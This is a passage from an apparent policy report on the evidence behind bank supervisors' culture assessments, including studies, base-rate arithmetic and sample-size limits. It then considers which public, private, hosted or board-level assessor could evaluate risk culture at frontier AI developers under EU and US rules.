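The record leaves out failures that supervision prevented. DNB's 2023 review describes a bank that wanted to check new customers more carefully. Managers explained that only sound clients served the bank's mission, gave employees better tools, set teams joint targets for quality and quantity, and trained people to criticise each other's work. If those changes kept a money launderer out, there was no scandal or official review, and the bank remains an anonymous example of good practice. DNB does not claim that its inspection caused the changes, which makes any supervisory success even harder to count.

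The record also leaves out false alarms, meaning banks whose culture worried the supervisor but which never got into trouble. FINMA's 382 points at Credit Suisse are hard to interpret without a comparison. In the same press release, FINMA (2023) writes that it conducts around 20 extensive on-site reviews a year at each large bank, so UBS must have had about as many, but FINMA does not give the number of points it raised there. The Credit Suisse total would be a strong warning if UBS had 100 points, but would mean little if UBS had 350. The strictest supervision category, which Credit Suisse entered only in 2020, is better evidence because FINMA had until then always kept the bank one step lower.

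Estimating how often a warning is right also requires the share of all banks that fail in a given period (the base rate), which cannot be calculated from four disasters.

Hindsight makes old warnings look clearer than they were. The OCC's reviewers knew which bank to study, which complaints mattered and what happened later. The examiners in 2010 were looking at a bank with a good reputation, an executive with a sensible answer and many other documents. They told the inspector general that newspapers often publish such articles about banks and do not always have the facts. That is a fair reason to discount the articles but a poor excuse for their handling of the complaints, because examiners' own assessments in 2010, 2011 and 2012 ranked sales violations as the top category of EthicsLine referrals.

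Reviews of culture that begin after a scandal are the most prone to hindsight bias. The Australian supervisor's inquiry into Commonwealth Bank of Australia reported in 2018, after a money-laundering case against the bank became public, and Salz began his review of Barclays the month after the Libor notice. People who already know that a bank misbehaved will find something in its culture to explain it. They would need to examine a similar bank without a scandal just as closely to learn whether it had the same faults.

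Dated documents are the best protection against hindsight, so Turner's letter of April 2012 is better evidence than his testimony in July. DNB is better placed than most supervisors to use such documents. By 2015 it had completed more than 50 inspections in the same format, and most of those firms presumably never had a public scandal. An independent researcher, bound by the same secrecy as DNB's staff, could read the old ratings without knowing what later happened to each firm, sort them by seriousness, and only then look up the outcomes. The published results could be totals that name no firm. If the firms rated red or orange had done no worse than those rated green, DNB would have evidence that its ratings did not predict outcomes, which it could not get from reviewing a failed bank.

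## What statistical studies say about culture and later losses

A handful of scandals cannot show how often a poor culture leads to trouble. Several groups of researchers have instead followed dozens or hundreds of banks, most of which never had a scandal. A supervisor can rely on culture assessments as a warning only if culture differs between banks and lasts for years, a worse culture is followed by larger losses, and an outside assessor can see the difference early enough to act. Most studies test only one or two of these three conditions.

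### Banks that did badly in two crises

Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, and bank shares fell sharply. *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011) examines whether the American banks that suffered most that autumn also suffered most in 2007 and 2008. A bank hit hard in 1998 could have become more careful, or it could have kept the business that caused the trouble.

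The study covered 347 listed firms, nearly all of them banks, that existed in both 1998 and 2006. The researchers measured how far each firm's shares fell between early August 1998 and their lowest point that year. The average fall was 26%. A firm whose shares fell 12.5 percentage points (one standard deviation) further than another's lost about six percentage points more a year in the later crisis, after the researchers allowed for size, borrowing and several other differences. It was also five percentage points more likely to fail by the end of 2009. That is a large difference, because only 26 of the 347 firms (7.5%) failed. The researchers counted some rescues as failures, including the sale of Bear Stearns for less than its market price.

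Two checks make the result hard to dismiss as chance. Share returns in an ordinary period of 1997 did not predict which banks would suffer ten years later, and the losses of 1998 did not predict returns in the calm years of 2005 and 2006, so the weakness showed only under stress. The result was also not detectably different at the 43% of firms that had the same chief executive in 1998 and 2006. The lasting weakness therefore seems to have come more from the bank than from the person running it, which fits the case of Credit Suisse, where replacing almost all the executives did not fix the culture.

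Executives' accounts of what they had learned were a poor guide to how their banks fared. Lehman Brothers had the same chief executive in both crises, and in March 2008 a newspaper quoted him as saying "We learned a ton in '98". Lehman collapsed that September. A senior executive at Credit Suisse told one of the researchers that the bank had come through 2007 and 2008 relatively well because of what it had learned in 1998.

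Still, a supervisor who expected every weak bank of 1998 to do badly again would have been wrong about more than half of them. Of the 347 firms, 51 were in the worst-performing third in both crises. If the two crises had been unrelated, there would have been about 39 (a ninth of the firms). So about 44% of the worst third in 1998 were there again, when chance alone would give 33%. Among the smaller half of the firms, the 1998 returns had no predictive power.

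This study did not measure culture. Tulane University's *Research Notes* (2012) describes the published article's findings as consistent with a lasting risk culture, lasting features of the business model, or both. The 51 firms that did badly in both crises shared several features that were visible in their accounts. In the three years before the later crisis, they grew 70% faster than the other firms. They had about 30% more assets for each dollar of equity, and short-term borrowing made up 18% of their liabilities, compared with 8.5% at the other firms. When the researchers accounted for growth, the link between performance in the two crises weakened by a quarter. Culture may explain some of the remaining link, but so may other factors the researchers could not measure.

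### The standing of the risk manager

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured something closer to what a supervisor examines. They used company reports to build an index of how strong the risk staff were at 74 of the largest American bank holding companies, the companies that own banks. They recorded whether each company had a chief risk officer and, as a proxy for that officer's power, whether the officer was among its five best-paid executives and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. They also recorded how often the board's risk committee met and whether its members had banking experience. The FSB's draft also listed the chief risk officer's standing among its signs.

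The researchers compared each company with itself from 2000 to 2008, so the result cannot be explained by some companies always being more cautious than others. When a company's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk was 0.62 standard deviations lower the next year. Tail risk here means how far the company's shares fell, on average, on the worst 5% of days for the American stock market.

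In 2007 and 2008, companies with a high index in 2006 had fewer bad loans and held fewer of the riskier mortgage securities, but their profitability and share returns were not significantly higher. A revised version, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), also titled *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, covered 72 companies and averaged the index over 2005 and 2006. It found that companies with a high index did earn more and have better share returns during the crisis. The result on bad loans is more dependable because it appears in both versions.

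The index's main weakness is that it measures formal standing, and a company can pay its risk officer well and ignore the advice. Ellul and Yerramilli's main alternative hypothesis was that banks appoint risk managers to satisfy supervisors while the trading desks keep the real power. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, raises the same possibility for banks that the law now requires to have a risk committee and a chief risk officer, since they may regard both as a nuisance. The index may have predicted risk partly because companies could still choose how much power to give their risk managers. If supervisors began to reward a high index, it would probably predict risk less well.

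### A score from the supervisor's own files

Suss, Bholat and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying culture and its implications for bank riskiness*, scored the culture of 150 British banks and building societies, which are customer-owned lenders. They avoided the tools that DNB relies on. In their view, staff in interviews and surveys may try to make a good impression, or may think an odd habit is normal because they know no other workplace. Staff may also change their behaviour when observed.

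The researchers used 20 indicators from six sources available to regulators. These included late or inaccurate regulatory returns, the age and gender mix of senior staff, customer complaints, internal fraud and whistleblowers' reports to the supervisor. They scaled each indicator from 0 to 1 and took the average. O'Connor reports in *Efficacy of staff surveys for measuring culture questioned* that the data ran from 2014 to 2020.

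The researchers compared the culture score with several measures of risk, mainly the z-score, which shows how many standard deviations a bank's return on assets would have to fall to wipe out its equity. A bank with an average return on assets of 1%, equity worth 7% of assets, and a standard deviation in returns of 0.8 percentage points has a z-score of (1 + 7) / 0.8, or 10. A culture score one standard deviation better was associated with 25% less risk two years later. The researchers also wrote that banks two standard deviations below average have a 50% higher risk of failure, which appears to be the same estimate doubled. *Organisational culture and bank risk* (Suss, Bholat and colleagues, 2021), the underlying working paper, calls the evidence robust in its abstract. But the z-score estimates how close a bank is to insolvency, and a bank with a poor z-score usually survives.

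A more serious problem is that the culture score already partly measures risk. Two of its components are how risky the bank's assets are compared with its peers' assets, based on regulatory risk weights, and how much extra capital supervisors have demanded. A bank that supervisors regard as risky therefore gets a worse culture score and then turns out to be risky. The study would be more convincing as evidence about culture if the link held without those two components.

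Other indicators are hard to interpret. Many whistleblower reports might worsen a bank's score, yet a Wells Fargo executive said that complaints showed a healthy culture, and either interpretation could be right for a particular bank. The researchers warn that banks would manipulate the indicators if they knew which ones counted. But the score is much cheaper than an inspection, and a supervisor could update it for every bank in the country, while DNB inspects about ten firms a year. The score might be most useful for choosing which firms to inspect.

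### Staff surveys, loan files and public statements

Supervisors usually assess a bank's board, but risk culture may differ across the bank. *Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions* reports on staff surveys in 113 business units at three major banks. In 95% of the units, staff shared a common view of their risk culture, whether good or bad. Scores varied between units within each bank, so an assessor who saw only the board could miss a unit where people thought very differently. Staff handled risk better where a good risk culture was combined with solid procedures. The study covered only three banks and measured behaviour, not losses.

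This is consistent with Suss and colleagues' doubts about surveys. Employees can agree about their unit because they judge it accurately, or because they have all stopped noticing the same bad habit.

Nguyen, Nguyen and Sila (2023), in *Does Corporate Culture Affect Bank Risk-Taking?*, examined individual corporate and retail loans. Banks with an aggressively competitive culture approved more applications, lent to weaker borrowers and used fewer covenants (conditions that protect the lender if a borrower's finances worsen). They later lost more on their loans and added more to the risk of the whole financial system. Banks that emphasised control and safety did the opposite. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing how culture could lead to losses, because it tracks the lending decisions that connect them. The association could still have another cause, such as owners who want fast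 growth and hire managers to match.

Inconsistency in how a bank describes its culture may also be a warning sign. *Communicating Culture Consistently* (Grennan, 2022) found that banks which described their culture differently to different audiences created less value, and that this pattern appeared in several downturns. An assessor could easily compare what a bank tells investors with what it tells its staff, but would still have to find out why the two differ.

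*The Effects of Cultural Values on Bank Failures around the World* covers bank failures in 92 countries from 2000 to 2014. It looks at national culture, which all the banks in a country share. Failures were more common in individualist countries, where managers took more risk with their portfolios. They were also more common in countries that scored high on "masculinity", a scale of how far a society values competition and achievement, partly because governments there let banks hold less cash and rescued them less often. These findings are useful background for a supervisor but don't help it decide which of its own banks to worry about.

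### Trouble can sour a culture

A culture assessment can appear to predict a bank's failure when the losses behind the failure also caused the poor culture. Suppose a lender's property loans start to go bad in 2019. The chief executive, who knows before anyone outside the bank, cuts meetings short, snaps at the chief risk officer and stops circulating the figures. An assessor who visits in 2020 finds a dominant leader and a frightened board, and the bank fails in 2021. A statistical study would count the culture finding as a successful prediction because it came a year before the failure.

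This is reverse causation, and measuring culture before losses does not remove it, because banks often know about losses long before they report them. The two-year gap that Suss and colleagues used helps more than a one-year gap. They also matched banks that were alike in other respects and used an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts culture but can affect risk only through culture. The results of both methods suggested that culture affects risk. The weak point of the instrumental variable is the assumption that it affects risk only through culture, which researchers have to argue for and cannot fully test.

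Ellul and Yerramilli's result could be biased in either direction. A company with an aggressive culture might take more risk and also keep its risk staff weak, which would make weak risk staff look more harmful than they are. But a company that takes a lot of risk might hire strong risk staff because it needs them, which would hide part of the benefit of good controls. The data showed some of this second pattern, since companies with less capital and more derivatives trading tended to have a higher index.

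To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked at what companies did after the shock of 1998. Companies with high tail risk that year had weaker risk functions than the others from 1999 to 2009, and they did not strengthen them any faster, although risk functions were growing stronger across the industry. This suggests that these companies were following a fixed way of doing business more than making a considered response to danger. Even so, a company may cut its risks and strengthen its risk staff at the same time, for example after a bad experience, without one change causing the other. Ellul and Yerramilli believed that this happens and that strong risk staff also restrain risk-taking, but they found the two effects very difficult to tell apart. They claimed only that changes in companies' appetite for risk could not explain the whole result.

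Loan files can partly show whether losses caused a bank's poor culture, because a loan's terms record how the bank behaved before any loss on that loan. If a bank's culture was assessed as poor in 2015 and it lent more loosely in 2016, losses on the 2016 loans cannot have caused the poor culture. Earlier losses still could have, since a bank in trouble sometimes takes more risk to try to recover.

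Reverse causation is a bigger risk in DNB's own records than in the academic samples, because DNB often inspects a firm after something has raised concern. If those firms later did worse than the rest, whatever raised the concern might explain it as well as the culture finding would.

### What each study supports

The most consistent finding in these studies is a link between culture, or something like it, and later losses. They provide much weaker evidence that an assessor can recognize a dangerous culture in time.

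| Study | Culture differs and lasts | Goes with later losses | An outsider can see it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fahlenbrach and colleagues | Some weakness lasts, perhaps culture | Yes, for share prices and failures | Only growth and borrowing, from the accounts |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | Weak risk staff stayed relatively weak after 1998 | Yes, for tail risk and bad loans | Formal standing, from public reports |
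| Suss and colleagues | Differs between banks; the sector average was stable | Yes, for estimated risk | Possibly, from supervisors' data |
| *Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions* | Differs even within a bank | Not tested | Not tested |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Differs between banks | Yes, for loan losses | Not tested |

Even the entries in the last column come from researchers who built their measures knowing that a crisis had happened. None of them tested DNB's kind of inspection. Their results make it plausible that DNB is looking at something that matters, but they do not show that its specialists can recognise it, or that they see more than a supervisor could from growth, borrowing and the chief risk officer's pay.

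### One flagged bank in eleven

Assessors who can recognise a dangerous culture may still raise mostly false alarms about failure, because few banks fail. Suppose five of 100 banks fail over some period and assessors flag 55, in line with DNB's finding of serious problems on more than half of boards. Even if all five failures are among the 55, only one flagged bank in eleven fails.

More selective assessors do slightly better. Sensitivity is the share of failing banks that the assessors flag, and specificity is the share of surviving banks that they clear. If both are 70%, the assessors flag on average 3.5 of the five failing banks and 28.5 of the 95 survivors, so about one in nine of the 32 flagged banks fails. The table also gives average fractions for assessors with no skill and assessors who are right 90% of the time.

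| Assessors | Banks flagged | Failures among them | Share of flagged banks that fail | Failures among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill, flag 55 at random | 55 | 2.75 | 5% | 2.25 of 45 |
| Flag 55 and catch every failure | 55 | 5 | 9% | 0 of 45 |
| 70% sensitivity and specificity | 32 | 3.5 | 11% | 1.5 of 68 |
| 90% sensitivity and specificity | 14 | 4.5 | 32% | 0.5 of 86 |

Five failures in 100 is a reasonable rate to assume. Even during the worst financial crisis in decades, only 7.5% of firms in Fahlenbrach and colleagues' sample failed. At that rate, about five out of six banks flagged by assessors with 70% sensitivity and specificity would still survive. In quieter years the proportion would be higher.

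A flagged bank's one in eleven chance of failure is a good reason to hold a difficult conversation with its board, especially when the failure of a large bank would cost the public billions, but it is a poor reason to remove a director. In the best case in the table, the supervisor could also leave alone the 45 banks that the method clears and spend its time on the others.

When DNB finds a serious problem on a board, it is not forecasting that the firm will fail. Some flagged banks will have a poor culture and be lucky, and others will survive because they improved after the inspection. Both count as false alarms in the arithmetic, but that does not show that DNB was wrong about those boards. A failed bank that DNB had flagged does not prove DNB right either, because DNB flagged more than half of all boards, and assessors with no skill who flagged as many would probably have flagged that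 bank too.

### Why fifty inspections are too few

By 2015 DNB had completed 52 assessments. Suppose a researcher follows 50 such firms, 27 of which DNB had flagged, and three fail. Even if DNB had flagged all three, the best possible result, the chance that random flags would do as well is 27/50 × 26/49 × 25/48, or about 15%. Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. That would take five failures, all flagged, which has a probability of about 4%, compared with about 8% for four.

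If 5% of firms fail, a sample of 50 will include 2.5 failures on average, and the chance of it including the five or more needed to validate a method is only about 10%. Even a method that never missed a failure would therefore probably not be validated on this sample.

A disappointing result would be just as inconclusive. A method that let assessors catch 70% of failures would be valuable, but if three firms failed, the assessors would still miss at least two of them about 22% of the time. A critic could then cite a record that looks worse than guessing.

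If assessors have 70% sensitivity and specificity and 5% of firms fail, a researcher would need to follow roughly 250 firms to have a good chance of detecting the assessors' skill. At ten inspections a year, DNB would need 25 years to assess that many. Only 20 of DNB's assessments were at banks, and other kinds of firm fail for different reasons.

The academic studies found effects with as few as 72 banks because every bank has a share price or a z-score each year, which provides evidence even if the bank never gets into trouble. DNB's record could be tested in a similar way against events that are more common than failure, such as a large unexpected loss, a fine or a forced change of strategy. If 30% of firms had such an event, about 15 of 50 inspected firms would have one. Assessors with 70% sensitivity and specificity would flag 21 firms, and about half of those would have an event, compared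 with 4.5 of the other 29. A researcher would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

Fines can be a misleading measure of whether a supervisor's flags predict later trouble, because the supervisor will probably examine a flagged bank more closely and find more to fine. Flagged banks would then be fined more often even if the flags had no predictive value. Unexpected loan losses are a better measure, though a supervisor can also press a bank to recognise losses sooner.

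The researcher should also rank the same firms by growth, leverage and short-term borrowing on the date of each inspection, and check whether DNB's ratings improve on that ranking in predicting later losses. If they do not, DNB could rely on the firms' accounts for warning of losses, though it might still want to use the inspections to change how boards behave.

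## Who could assess culture at an AI developer

DNB can assess a bank without an invitation. It has legal powers over the bank, has usually known it for years and decides who may sit on its boards, so directors answer its questions even when they resent them. Anyone who wanted to assess the risk culture of a frontier AI developer would need a similar right to ask questions, enough access to see how its leaders make decisions, and the skill to interpret what they saw. European and American lawmakers have begun to regulate these companies, but they have not given any one body all three.

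### What DNB can rely on

DNB's programme depends on five conditions that have little to do with psychology. The table compares them with the situation at frontier AI developers in October 2026.

| What DNB relies on | At frontier AI developers |
|---|---|
| Legal authority over a licensed firm | The European Union has powers over models, but the firms need no licence |
| A permanent relationship | Regular technical talks in Europe, and nobody who follows the boards |
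| Approval of directors | Does not exist |
| Many comparable firms | Perhaps 5 to 15 |
| Confidentiality | Strong rules in European proceedings, weaker protection in American lawsuits |

DNB can be polite to banks because a bank that loses its licence has to stop taking deposits. An AI developer in Europe or the United States, however, can train and sell models without a licence.

The permanent relationship matters even before an inspection starts. According to Conley and colleagues, DNB's specialists first do desk research with the bank's ordinary supervisors, covering its strategic priorities, operational problems and governance. They use a file that others have built up over years to choose what to focus on, and then which strategic decision to reconstruct. An assessor who arrived at an AI developer today would have to choose mostly from what the company had published or decided to hand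 over.

Confidentiality may be the least obvious gap. American courts recognise a bank examination privilege, which lets bank supervisors keep many of their frank exchanges with a bank out of private lawsuits. AI developers have no equivalent. If a director told an assessor that the company had released a model too early, a plaintiff's lawyer might later read the interview notes, and the company's lawyers would warn the director of this.

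### Europe's measure on risk culture

The closest thing to a legal text on culture at AI developers is part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code is voluntary, and companies that sign and follow it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, one of three, applies only to the few providers whose models carry "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most capable models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, hosts a copy of this chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*, which includes the drafters' commentary.

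Measure 8.3 commits signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. They must also take appropriate measures so that the people responsible for systemic risks "take a reasoned and balanced approach" to them. The measure gives seven examples of indicators:

1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by clearly explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
2. People can communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them.
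3. Staff who assess and reduce these risks have incentives and enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to raise them and understand the framework.
5. Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on the reports.
6. The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
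7. The company does not retaliate against anyone who publishes work-related information about systemic risks, or gives it to the authorities, with reasonable grounds to believe it is true.

The first three come close to the FSB's indicators on tone, challenge and incentives. The other four are about people who raise concerns. The code covers this subject in more detail than how a board reaches its decisions, which suits companies whose researchers may see a danger long before the directors do.

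An assessor using the list could still misjudge a developer. A developer could present a busy reporting channel as proof of a healthy culture, as Wells Fargo did with its 700 complaints. The useful part of the fifth indicator is whether the company acted on the reports, which an assessor can check by tracing a sample of them to their outcomes. The sixth indicator is the easiest to satisfy because a company needs only a policy and an annual email.

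The measure also has modest legal force. It lists its indicators as "examples" joined by "and/or", so a signatory can argue that it promotes a healthy culture in some other way. The measure does not require an outsider to judge the culture or observe meetings.

The neighbouring measure, 8.1, gives an assessor more to work with. It sets out an arrangement that counts as compliance:

- A board committee or a suitable independent body oversees how the company manages systemic risk.
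- Executives who run the risky work, such as the head of research, own the risks.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not also run research or product development.
- Someone such as a head of internal audit tells the overseeing body whether the system works, with outside help "as appropriate".

Much of this resembles a bank's control functions. When the posts are filled, an assessor can more easily ask what the monitoring executive objected to last year and what happened next, though filling them does not guarantee that anyone contradicts the chief executive.

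Measure 10.1 may be the most useful of all. Signatories must keep track of the processes, measures and "key decisions" in their systemic risk management so that they can show them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. Signatories do not have to keep the records in one place, but an outsider could still use them to reconstruct a release decision, much as DNB reconstructs an acquisition, provided that the company also recorded who disagreed.

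The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the measure on culture. Many of the 21 do not build models powerful enough for that chapter to apply to them. Meta is the best-known company that has not signed. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information and must show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

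### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can request documents and information under Article 91, evaluate a model, require measures and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

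These powers are much stronger over models than over people. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the access that the Commission may request for an evaluation, which includes a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can request access as deep as the company's own employees have, and can make the company switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. The list does not include board minutes, interviews or meetings, so an official could inspect almost any part of a model without learning whether anyone had argued against releasing it.

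The AI Office's best opportunity to ask about culture comes just before an evaluation. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the office to start a "structured dialogue" with a provider about the provider's internal testing, safeguards and other procedures for reducing systemic risk. In that dialogue, an official could reasonably ask how a safety team's objection reaches the person who decides on a release, although the company would choose who answered.

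Even if the Office learned that the objection had led to no change, it might struggle to demand a remedy. The grounds for requiring measures in the European Commission's *Article 93* include failures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 of the Act, but the safety and security chapter, with its measure on culture, concerns Article 55. To enforce that article, the Commission would need an evaluation that had raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can also restrict or withdraw a model, but that would be a drastic response to a docile board. Article 93 is therefore better suited to dealing with a dangerous model than with a docile board at a developer that has not yet released one.

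The Commission cannot easily order a culture assessment, but a company could volunteer for one. Christoph explains that during a structured dialogue, a provider may offer commitments to address a systemic risk, and the Commission can then make those commitments legally binding. A developer under pressure could offer to undergo an outside culture assessment every two years. The Commission would have to accept that poor decision-making contributed to the risk, but it would not need a new law.

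In practice the Office has started cautiously. Its preferred tool is the technical compliance dialogue, a series of talks about how a company assesses and reduces risks. These talks are the closest equivalent to DNB's permanent relationship with a bank, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that they will continue and perhaps intensify. In March, before the Office could compel providers to share information, an official complained that larger ones had been hesitant to do so (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The Office has since sent its first formal requests to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. These requests covered security and copyright, and culture will probably come later.

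### American transparency laws

American states have mainly asked developers to describe their own practices. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover their internal governance and use of outside assessors. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

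The law gives nobody a right to observe how a developer's leaders make decisions, but it forbids false or misleading statements about whether a company follows its own framework. If a framework promised that a safety committee could stop a release, an investigator with reason to doubt that promise could ask whether the committee had ever tried to stop one. Because this question would be narrow and asked only after suspicion had arisen, it would be closer to the American practice of weighing a company's culture after an offence than to DNB's inspections.

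New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, creates an office for large frontier developers within the state's Department of Financial Services. The department already examines banks and insurers, so the office's staff will have colleagues who know how to follow a firm from year to year. The office will oversee disclosure and incident reporting but will not approve directors.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. A company that lets assessors in under such an agreement can also ask them to leave when the findings become uncomfortable.

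### Four possible assessors

Four kinds of assessor could examine culture at an AI developer. They differ in what they could see, whom they depend on and what they could make the company do.

| Assessor | Access | Independence | Power to require change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public supervisor | Documents and models by law in Europe; no right to attend meetings | Takes no money from the company, but answers to politicians | Fines and limits on a model |
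| Licensed private auditor | Whatever the contract or a future law allows | The company usually chooses and pays | None, unless a law attaches consequences to the report |
| Evaluator hosted by the company | Could be the widest from day to day | Needs the host's goodwill to stay | None, beyond advice and publicity |
| The company's own board | Everything, in principle | Part of what needs assessing | Can dismiss the chief executive, unless a controlling shareholder objects |

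A public supervisor looks strongest on paper but lacks staff. When the code appeared, its drafters urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and the whole team working on the Act to 200. They also wrote that the Commission was losing the best technical people because of its hiring rules, and that nobody in the Office was assigned to track where the technology was heading. Christoph cites a later report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A ten-person culture team, the size of DNB's, would take up a tenth of a 100-person safety unit, and the unit's managers would have to justify not using those people to test models.

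The Office would not need so many people. If there are ten developers and it assesses each one every two years, it would do five assessments a year, half of DNB's pace at its busiest. Five people might be enough if at least one can follow a technical argument about a model's dangers. The Office could try to borrow outsiders instead, but the Act requires the independent experts it appoints for evaluations to have particular expertise in AI, so a good organisational psychologist may not qualify.

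Private auditors can hire whomever they like, and companies are used to letting them in, but they work for the company they assess. The code defines an "independent external" party as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. A small auditing firm that earned a third of its income from one developer would not meet this definition, and there are so few developers that most specialist auditing firms would have the same problem. A public body could collect a fee from all the developers and assign the auditors itself.

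The audit report also must reach someone who will act on it. At Barclays, a consultancy's report on the culture of one unit went to a senior manager while the supervisor was still assessing the bank from outside. An auditor of an AI developer should send the report to the supervisor and the non-executive directors on the same day.

An evaluator who works inside the company might learn more than either of them. Over months of ordinary meetings, the evaluator would see whose objections count, and a team would find it hard to postpone every sensitive topic for that long. But the company can end the visit, and an evaluator who hopes to return has a reason to be tactful, even if the company pays nothing.

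Outside experts who are both informed and independent are hard to find. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, its rules require it to consider any contract with a developer over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object to the choice of expert. Evaluators who know a company well often learned about it by working for it, and Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as already thin. An assessment of culture could ease the problem by using two people. A former hosted evaluator would only explain technical matters, and an assessor from another field who had never worked for an AI company would write the findings.

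An AI developer's own board has the best access to the company and a legal reason to use it. Conley and colleagues recount that a Delaware court's 1996 *Caremark* decision raised the prospect that directors could be personally liable if they completely failed to set up a system for learning of legal violations. A board can meet this low standard without asking whether people are afraid to disagree. DNB found that many banks were too pleased with their own risk culture, and there is little reason to expect AI company founders to be more modest. A board may also have power in name only. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, is Meta's chief executive and controls most of its shareholder votes, the kind of arrangement that DNB's head of supervision wants to examine.

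A combination is likely to work better than any of the four alone. The AI Office could accept an assessment as a binding commitment and approve the team. Independent assessors would do the interviews, and the board would have to respond to the findings in writing. The Office could then enforce the commitment without having to prove that a culture was bad.

### Supervision like a bank's

A more ambitious proposal is to supervise frontier developers like banks, with a licence, examiners permanently assigned to each company and perhaps official approval of directors. Parliaments would not need to legislate much on culture, since a general duty like the one DNB relies on could allow supervisors to ask AI developers the same questions DNB asks banks.

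The strongest objection is that such a duty gives officials power to make subjective judgments. One in-house lawyer told Conley and colleagues that "if you want to change the law you have to go to The Hague", where the Dutch parliament sits, and that supervisors should not turn broad principles into rules of their own. Writing the standards down does not fully answer this objection, because Conley and colleagues warn that explicit cultural standards could become stealth regulation beyond DNB's mandate.

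The solution is for someone other than the supervisor to set the standards. Europe's code partly does this, since independent experts drafted it with comments from companies and civil society, and the signatories agreed to it. The Commission's procedure for fines has another safeguard that DNB's culture inspections lack, because a company can see the documents behind the preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to answer them in writing.

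Political misuse is a greater danger with AI developers than with banks. Politicians may care a great deal about what a widely used model tells voters, but they seldom care how a bank's directors talk to each other, though one banker did complain to the researchers that DNB was "being pushed by politicians". Governments also buy AI systems, so an official whose department had quarrelled with a supplier could have a motive to judge its culture poor. If the same official approved directors, somebody could lose their job as a result.

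For this reason it would be sensible to leave out director approval, at least at first, though that power gives DNB much of its influence. Assessors could limit their findings to how a company makes decisions, and have no say in what its products may express or who it sells them to. They should also sit in a body that ministers cannot easily direct. Central banks like DNB usually have this protection by law, but the European Commission is led by politicians, and the head of New York's financial department serves under the governor.

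The small number of firms creates other problems. The European code's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under its systemic-risk rules. They warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the Act's computing threshold unless the Commission updated it, but most of the companies this added would not be at the frontier. Ten companies are too few to test statistically whether assessments predict trouble, and assessing the same ten repeatedly would add little independent evidence. Assessors would also struggle to learn what is normal. DNB had seen dozens of boards before it described typical patterns, whereas a team assessing AI developers might treat the first company's habits as the standard for the rest.

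Companies would also be harder to keep anonymous. DNB can publish an example about "a bank" because it could be any of many banks. If an assessor wrote that an AI developer's chief executive had ignored the head of safety before a launch, journalists could quickly identify the company. The supervisor would have to publish almost nothing or name the company, and the prospect of being named would make directors more guarded.

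Because there are few AI developers, examiners would also have few potential employers in the industry. Examiners with the right technical knowledge could probably earn far more at a company they examine, so they might avoid offending future colleagues. Banking supervisors have the same problem, but they can rotate staff among many banks. A waiting period before examiners could join a developer would help, though it would also put off some applicants.

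### Auditors with a state licence

Other proposals rely on private auditors and have the state check them. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state recognise private organisations that certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over harm. Another Californian bill, AB 1405, proposed enrolling AI auditors with the state and giving the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

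Supporters of private certification can point out that private organisations can pay technical staff more than a government can, that several auditors could try different methods, and that no official would be able to punish a company by calling its culture bad. But a certificate that protects against lawsuits is worth a lot of money, so a developer has a strong incentive to look for the most lenient certifier. This problem would be worse for assessments of culture, because a generous opinion about a boardroom is almost impossible to refute, while a false claim that a company tested a model can be disproved.

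An auditor could assess only what others can check, such as whether each reported concern got an answer, whether the chief risk officer's objections appear in the papers that the board received, and whether the company changed a decision after one of those objections. This assessment would cover less than DNB's and would miss a board whose members never objected at all, but a company would find it much harder to pay for a favourable result.

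Voluntary arrangements like these sometimes become law. Conley and colleagues mention the international accounting standards, which began with a private body and are now compulsory for companies in more than eighty countries. But accountants had long experience of measuring profits before governments adopted their rules. Nobody has comparable experience of assessing culture at AI developers, so a legislature that made such audits compulsory now would be requiring an untested method.

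### Would the Dutch method travel?

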